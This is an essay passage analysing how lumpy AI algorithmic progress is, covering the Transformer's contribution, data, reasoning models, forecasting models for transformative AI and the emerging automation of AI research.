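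The team did not test different data sets, so the table leaves out a major source of progress. If we include their rough estimates for data and tokens, 3 and 1.6, the Transformer's log share is about 61% at the 2023 budget but only about 41% at the small scale of the first experiments. The share of a scale-dependent step changes with the budget, so no single figure is correct.

The 72% is also a share of the gain from better methods alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that training computation grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. If we include that growth, the Transformer's share falls to 27%. The lower figure supports Hanson's view if we treat the growth in computation as a long series of small steps by chipmakers and investors. But the Transformer gave companies a better reason to pay for more computation, so it may have caused some of that growth.

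### How one insight can look like steady progress

A scale-dependent step can produce a smooth trend without any further discoveries. If everyone had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and never improved it, while training budgets kept growing, the new models' lead over LSTMs trained on the same budget would have grown every year. A chart of efficiency would therefore have risen steadily.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for Transformers with mixture of experts, whose budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year. The efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer.

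Hanson's opponents can therefore explain a steady exponential with one large insight and a steady supply of chips. But Hanson can reply that most of the insight's value arrived gradually and depended on other people's work. The gain of 352 requires 10^22 operations. At 2017 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77.

The same result affects how far a large developer can get ahead. If the best methods help more at larger scales, a company with a big budget gains both from the extra computation and from using it more efficiently. A rival with less money would fall behind even if it knew every method.

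### Data and the smaller improvements

Changes in network design may be too small to explain recent progress. The computation needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, according to a guess in Epoch AI's review, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The review describes this as hard to explain by design alone, because the two models do not look that different.

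Some estimates are even higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, looks at the least computation any model has used to reach each level of ability. This method is sensitive to small accidents. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, matched it with about a fifth of the computation, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

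Better data is the most likely source of the rest. To test this, researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. With 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain on a set of ten fairly easy tests, while better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data therefore accounted for 66% of the combined gain.

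The oldest recipe in this comparison was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer. So the result does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who also found only modest gains from later changes in design. The gains from data and recipes also overlapped, so together they came to about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold we would get by multiplying them.

Progress in data looks more like Hanson's small steps. The 2019 collection was web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later teams collected far more of the web, extracted the text more carefully, and trained classifiers to choose pages that would improve a model. The gain averaged about 1.5-fold a year. It may be smaller for the largest models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text. The recipes may matter more for those models because they keep very large training runs stable.

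Distillation can produce a large measured gain in one step. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with about 3% of the training computation. That is a gain of more than 30-fold, but only if we ignore the computation used to train the teacher.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that the Transformer was a large step and that later changes to the core learning method were small ones, which together have brought a less than tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer inputs and improvements for particular chips separately. Chip-specific improvements have a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

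As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could come from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from chip-specific work and 8 from better data. Data, the largest factor, would account for 33% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses that fit the total, and he stresses that he has no experience training language models.

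Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has far more experience and describes a longer series of discoveries. In a 2025 essay he wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. It takes about 13 of the 1.2-fold gains, multiplied together, to equal one tenfold gain, so whether his account favours Hanson's view depends on how many small gains a company finds for each large one.

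Amodei also guessed that such improvements add up to about a fourfold gain each year. He did not say how often "once in a while" is, but if a company finds one tenfold improvement every five years, that improvement supplies a third of the total. If it finds one every two years, the share is 83%.

Byrnes doubts the fourfold figure, which would mean a gain of thousands of times over the seven years or so that Amodei has worked on Transformers. He suspects that some of the gain counts computation twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it uses falls from 60% to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, they could claim a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only more chips used as efficiently as before.

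A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that Byrnes goes too far. In one of its examples, openly documented models show a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data. It also credits a newer optimiser, Muon, with about a twofold gain. Companies keep many methods secret, so published research probably misses part of the long series of small steps that Amodei describes.

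None of these accounts fully explains the measured progress. Epoch AI notes that abilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation. Better data explains this more easily than methods whose benefits depend on scale. But some estimates still show rapid progress after excluding distilled models and synthetic data, so better data may not be enough either.

### Whether the Transformer was one step

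Researchers developed most of the Transformer's parts before the Transformer itself. By 2014 translation systems were using attention inside recurrent networks. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation was in use by 2016 and already sped up small networks, according to Josephson. In 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers removed the recurrent part and built the whole network around attention.

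Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the complete Transformer. They did not remove attention or the residual connections to measure what each contributed, so the 72% is the share of the whole design and may not be due to any one idea. If attention, residual connections, normalisation and the removal of recurrence were all essential, an equal split would give each of them 18%.

One reason to treat the package as a single step is how little people have improved it since. The four later changes in the Retro Transformer together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. If the Transformer had been part of a steady stream of improvements to network design, we would expect much larger gains over the following six years. However, the Retro Transformer keeps some modern choices, including AdamW and carefully tuned step sizes, so it probably makes the 2017 design look better than it was.

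Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translation system with 61 times less computation. This suggests a large jump in three years, but attention also spread through translation systems in that period, so the Transformer may not account for all of the gain.

The step, whether large or small, did not give its inventors a lasting lead. Google's researchers published the design, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Even if Google had kept the design secret, it might have tested it only on small models and missed much of the design's value.

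### Reasoning models

The studies of efficiency mostly stop before reasoning models, which are the best candidate for a large step since the Transformer. Developers typically use reinforcement learning to train a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers.

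Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that OpenAI would have needed on the order of ten times as much computation in GPT-4o's initial training to match o1 on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and two sets of mathematics problems. Epoch AI therefore describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some tests.

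That comparison holds with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 9.6 for the Transformer, but not with the 352 from the scaling experiments. If we add a tenfold step for reasoning models to the scaling experiments' results, the Transformer's log share falls from 72% to 56%, and reasoning models get 22%. This calculation is only illustrative, because one study measures the prediction of ordinary text and the other measures answers to hard questions. A tenfold gain in mathematics might be much smaller in writing or translation, where no program can easily check the result.

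About half of the gain may come from the training itself, which improves a model even when it answers without the long reasoning. The rest requires extra computation for every answer, so the step is worth less in practice than a tenfold saving in training.

Like the Transformer, reasoning models combined older parts. Researchers already knew that writing out steps helped language models, and reinforcement learning had produced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 but became very important at GPT-4's scale. If so, someone could have tried the idea years earlier and seen it fail. The timing of such a breakthrough would depend more on computation than on when a researcher first thinks of it.

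OpenAI kept many details of o1 secret, yet DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less training computation. This is better evidence that leads are short than the spread of the Transformer is, because OpenAI had tried to protect its method. Epoch AI attributes the quick response partly to the general speed of software progress, but thinks distillation may also have helped. If DeepSeek learned from o1's answers, the case shows how easily a rival can copy a large insight, but is weaker evidence about whether the rival could have found it alone.

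## Forecasting when transformative AI arrives

A forecaster can extend the trend of past progress, or estimate how many more breakthroughs are needed and how often they occur. Two simple models show how widely the resulting dates can differ.

### Extending a trend

METR, an AI evaluation group in Berkeley, California, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Suppose we want to know when a system will manage a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours:

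doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time near four months. The wait is therefore about 14 months at the faster pace and 24 months at the slower one. A task that takes a working year (2,000 hours) needs seven doublings, which take 28 months at the faster pace and 49 months at the slower one.

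This model assumes that the pace stays constant and that a particular time horizon marks the arrival of transformative AI. Nobody knows which horizon that is, or whether one exists. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a system that can complete a month-long programming task might still be unable to manage a hospital.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. METR fits a curve to each system's results, because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One simple curve of this kind is

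chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ horizon)

On this curve, a system with a horizon of 167 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take up to 42 hours. Reaching 80% on month-long tasks would take two more doublings of the horizon, or another 8 to 14 months.

### Waiting for missing breakthroughs

Suppose instead that transformative AI needs k breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, and that researchers make them at random, at an average rate of r a year. The average wait is k ÷ r years, and

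chance of arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If k is 2, the bracket is 1 + rt. With r = 0.2, or one breakthrough every five years, the average wait for two is ten years.

| Missing breakthroughs | Average wait | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 10 years | 12% | 59% | 91% |
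| 5 | 25 years | under 0.1% | 5% | 37% |

Counting AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models as the three breakthroughs since 2012 would support r = 0.2, but three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if everyone accepted that list, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.63 breakthroughs a year, so the average wait for two more could be anywhere from 3 to 45 years.

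The model also assumes that a breakthrough is equally likely every year, however much related work people have done. The repeated discovery of backpropagation suggests instead that a breakthrough becomes more likely once the necessary parts are available.

Lumpiness affects how certain a forecast can be as well as the date. If progress needs k equal steps, the typical error, relative to the average wait, is 1 ÷ √k. For two steps it is 71%, and for a hundred it is 10%. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that if AI arrives in one lump after an average of two centuries, there is a 1-in-200 chance of it arriving next year, which may be high enough to justify preparing now. If progress is less lumpy, he said, AI will take two centuries, give or take about 10%, and its arrival next year is almost impossible. So someone who believes in small steps should be confident about the date, provided they know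 how far there is to go and how fast the field is moving.

### When nothing may be missing

A forecaster who doesn't know k can give each possible value a probability and average the results. Suppose the trend would take three years to reach the necessary level of ability, while researchers look for any missing breakthroughs at the same time. Transformative AI then arrives when both have finished. Let the chance that nothing is missing be 30%, with 30% for one breakthrough and 40% for two, and keep r at 0.2. After three years,

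chance of arrival = 0.3 × 100% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.4 × 12% = 48%

The chance of arrival within ten years is 80%. The median wait is a little over three years, but the average is almost seven, because the cases with missing breakthroughs can take decades. Most of the chance of an early arrival comes from the possibility that k is zero.

Suppose the three years pass and the trend continues as expected, but transformative AI does not arrive. That rules out k = 0. The forecaster should then expect to wait another seven years on average, slightly longer than at the start. The date in a sensible forecast can keep receding if the evidence shows that something is missing, though people often mock forecasts that do this.

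The formula is also useful for checking whether a forecast is consistent. Demis Hassabis has spoken of one or two missing breakthroughs and, more recently, of a wait of two or three years. If he still holds both views, he expects a breakthrough every one to three years, which is faster than the field's record since 2012 by the count above.

### Hanson's survey of progress

Hanson has made his own forecast based on cumulative progress. He worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he attended a conference on probabilistic AI. There, as he explains in *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference roughly agreed, and over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question.

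If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace,

years remaining = 20 ÷ f − 20

| Expert and year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Years remaining at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
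| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. The sample is small and informal, with about 15 experts. Hanson tried to avoid one bias by asking people about their field as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around its successes.

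The forecast now looks much too slow, at least for language. Cardie's answer implied that computers would reach human level in about 2093, and Kautz's implied the 2190s. Language models already do many of the tasks that the field worked on in the 1990s, such as translation and summarising, about as well as most people. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Judges considered 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event. Commercial models now describe videos in fluent paragraphs. The survey could still prove right about some physical skills, such as grasping objects, where progress has been slower.

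The weakest assumption was that the pace of progress is constant. AI Impacts counted nine experts' views on this, of whom four saw acceleration, three saw none and two saw a slowdown. Kautz reported that progress in language had sped up noticeably in the previous five years, when deep learning arrived. Hanson also noted that progress had slowed if he looked back thirty years instead of twenty, because one advance, Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning, was so big.

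AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016 and got a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Two thirds of them thought progress was accelerating. The answers of people with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while those of the eight people with at least twenty years implied 142. We would expect this gap if most of the progress had been recent, but less experienced researchers may also be more easily impressed.

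The researchers' direct forecasts in 2016 also pointed to 2056. Earlier surveys had been less consistent. Grace (2015) observed in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that people gave dates thirty or forty years away, although most fields seemed to have covered only 5–10% of the distance in twenty years. One of her explanations was that Hanson's few respondents happened to come from slow fields or were hard to impress.

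Progress can speed up without the steps getting bigger, as long as researchers take them more often. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, or 0.25% a year. At that pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years, but if the pace doubled every five years, it would take 29. Hanson could be right that innovation comes mostly in small steps and still be wrong by centuries about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2019 he still thought it was at least a century away.

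### How well the trend has predicted

We can test the extrapolation against recent time horizons. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Extrapolating from o1 would have given 2.7 hours for February 2026 with a doubling every seven months, or 7.5 hours with a doubling every four months.

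METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so the seven-month forecast was too low and the four-month forecast was consistent with the result, though few people had a good reason to choose four months in December 2024. The extrapolation predicted the direction correctly but missed a change of pace that had just begun.

The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes to measure its horizon well. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The difference between 5 and 66 hours is 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace, which is longer than the predicted wait for month-long tasks.

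In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. He also complains that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. If those people were all twice as slow as a typical skilled worker, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem for forecasting, since AI might improve faster on tidy tasks than on the messy ones that make up most jobs.

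*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### A jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. They then added one more result to the earlier data and repeated the test.

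On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

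2024 brought both a breakthrough and a faster pace of progress, and the faster pace soon mattered more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index was rising by 6 points a year when a new method added 5 points at once and raised the pace to 15 a year. After two years, the jump has added 5 points and the faster pace has added 18, so a forecaster who measured only the jump would have missed most of the gain.

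The finding partly supports each side of the dispute. A single change in method seems to have altered the pace of progress, as Yudkowsky's side would expect, though its effect was tiny compared with those of the meta-innovations Hanson describes. But the steeper line consists of many later models, and what looks like one change may have been several. Epoch AI notes that developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and to spend more computation on each answer in the same few months. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the break may be less sharp than two straight lines suggest. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

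Another acceleration may have started in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have since grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

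In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump in capabilities at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Outsiders usually can't see such models, so for several months they may mistake a faster pace for a single jump.

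Whether an advance looks like a breakthrough can also depend on the measure. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and the president of the foundation that runs the test called it "a meaningful step change". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this score depended on special software around the model, and that Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral version. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap of about two months of progress at the average pace since GPT-4.

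### What people think is missing

Some forecasters think that no large insight is missing, or that none is needed before AI takes over much of the research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on METR's time horizons and in April 2026 estimated that these double every 4 to 4.5 months. Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings at Anthropic, that progress is several months ahead of that scenario. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back and decide that AGI dates from "about this time". The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that a perfect score on their test does not prove that a system is AGI.

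Other researchers point to specific abilities that current models lack. Yann LeCun, whose networks read cheques in the 1990s, maintained in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people and more scale alone would not fix this. He expected a system that can learn as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

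Patel thinks the main gap is continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn this way in any office job by 2032. He also thought the chance per year would fall sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep multiplying the computation they use for training. This view combines the two models. While computation grows quickly, researchers can try ideas at ever larger scales, so r may be unusually high for a few years and then drop.

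Sutskever and Patel made these forecasts before most of the evidence for the latest acceleration appeared. That evidence doesn't refute their forecasts, since a model can improve very quickly on tests that don't require the missing ability. A good test of their view would be whether a system that has worked in the same office for six months is much better at the job than a new copy of the same system.

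The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the June 2026 results, the median forecast gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. With r = 0.2, the experts' median wait of 24 years corresponds to about five missing breakthroughs.

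The answers from panels like this depend on how the institute asks its questions. In an earlier round, respondents gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario in which AI becomes a useful assistant but does not transform society. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises how that question was framed and notes that in another of the institute's surveys, different wording changed the estimated risk of human extinction 750,000-fold. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

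### AI that does AI research

Both models treat the pace of research as given, but AI now does part of that research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2021–2024. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

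Research output can grow more slowly than the amount of code researchers produce. If coding were half of a researcher's work and AI made it eight times faster, total output would rise only 1.8-fold, because the other half would take as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless concludes that the eightfold figure implies that researchers' output would more than double, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026).

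The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model. METR estimates that actual progress on well-specified tasks is only about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. People may overrate their own productivity, but even an accurate twelvefold gain in productivity could only double the rate of progress if experiments take just as long to run.

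METR staff who spent eleven weeks at the company attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If this means 80% of the extra pace, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raises that by two thirds. They ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a big research breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long.

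Outsiders will find it difficult to check any of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on X that publishing the causes would give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's August risk report said its models had not reached the company's warning threshold of two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models already had.

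Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure its strength by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms

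Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If their product exceeds 1, progress speeds up even without more people or chips. Using existing data, they calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, which makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

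A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. In this model, the loop eventually multiplies growth from outside sources, such as new staff, by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Yudkowsky used the same sum for his chain reaction. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the 9% figure is uncertain and seems to have been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that limited data, limited computation or slow experiments could end an acceleration early, but that they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

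The paper also bears on whether AI would speed up small steps, large ones or both. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check a result easily, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy improvements run out. Suppose training needs two processes, each taking half of the computation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55% of what it was, and even a thousandfold improvement leaves it just over 50%. Reducing the total much further requires improving the other process.

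Large insights may also be hard to automate because some methods, like the Transformer, show their full benefit only at large scale. An AI that proposes a hundred new architectures would still need enough chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. AI systems doing research would compete for the same chips.

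Yin and Wang's model of record-setting suggests that, if half of all attempts are radical resets, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 produces about 7.5 times as many successful refinements but only a third more successful resets. The model assumes that every attempt at something new is a random guess, so AI with good judgement about which ideas to try could do much better. AI recently helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, but mathematicians can check a proof without a large computer, while testing a new way to train a language model requires one.

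The combined forecast from earlier, which gave a 48% chance of transformative AI within three years, depends heavily on whether AI speeds up breakthroughs or only small steps. If AI doubles the pace of small steps only, the trend takes 18 months instead of three years, but the chance stays at 48% because any missing breakthroughs still arrive at the old rate. If AI also doubles the rate of breakthroughs, the chance rises to 64%. Cunningham and colleagues have asked laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. To tell these two cases apart, forecasters would also need to know how large those advances were.
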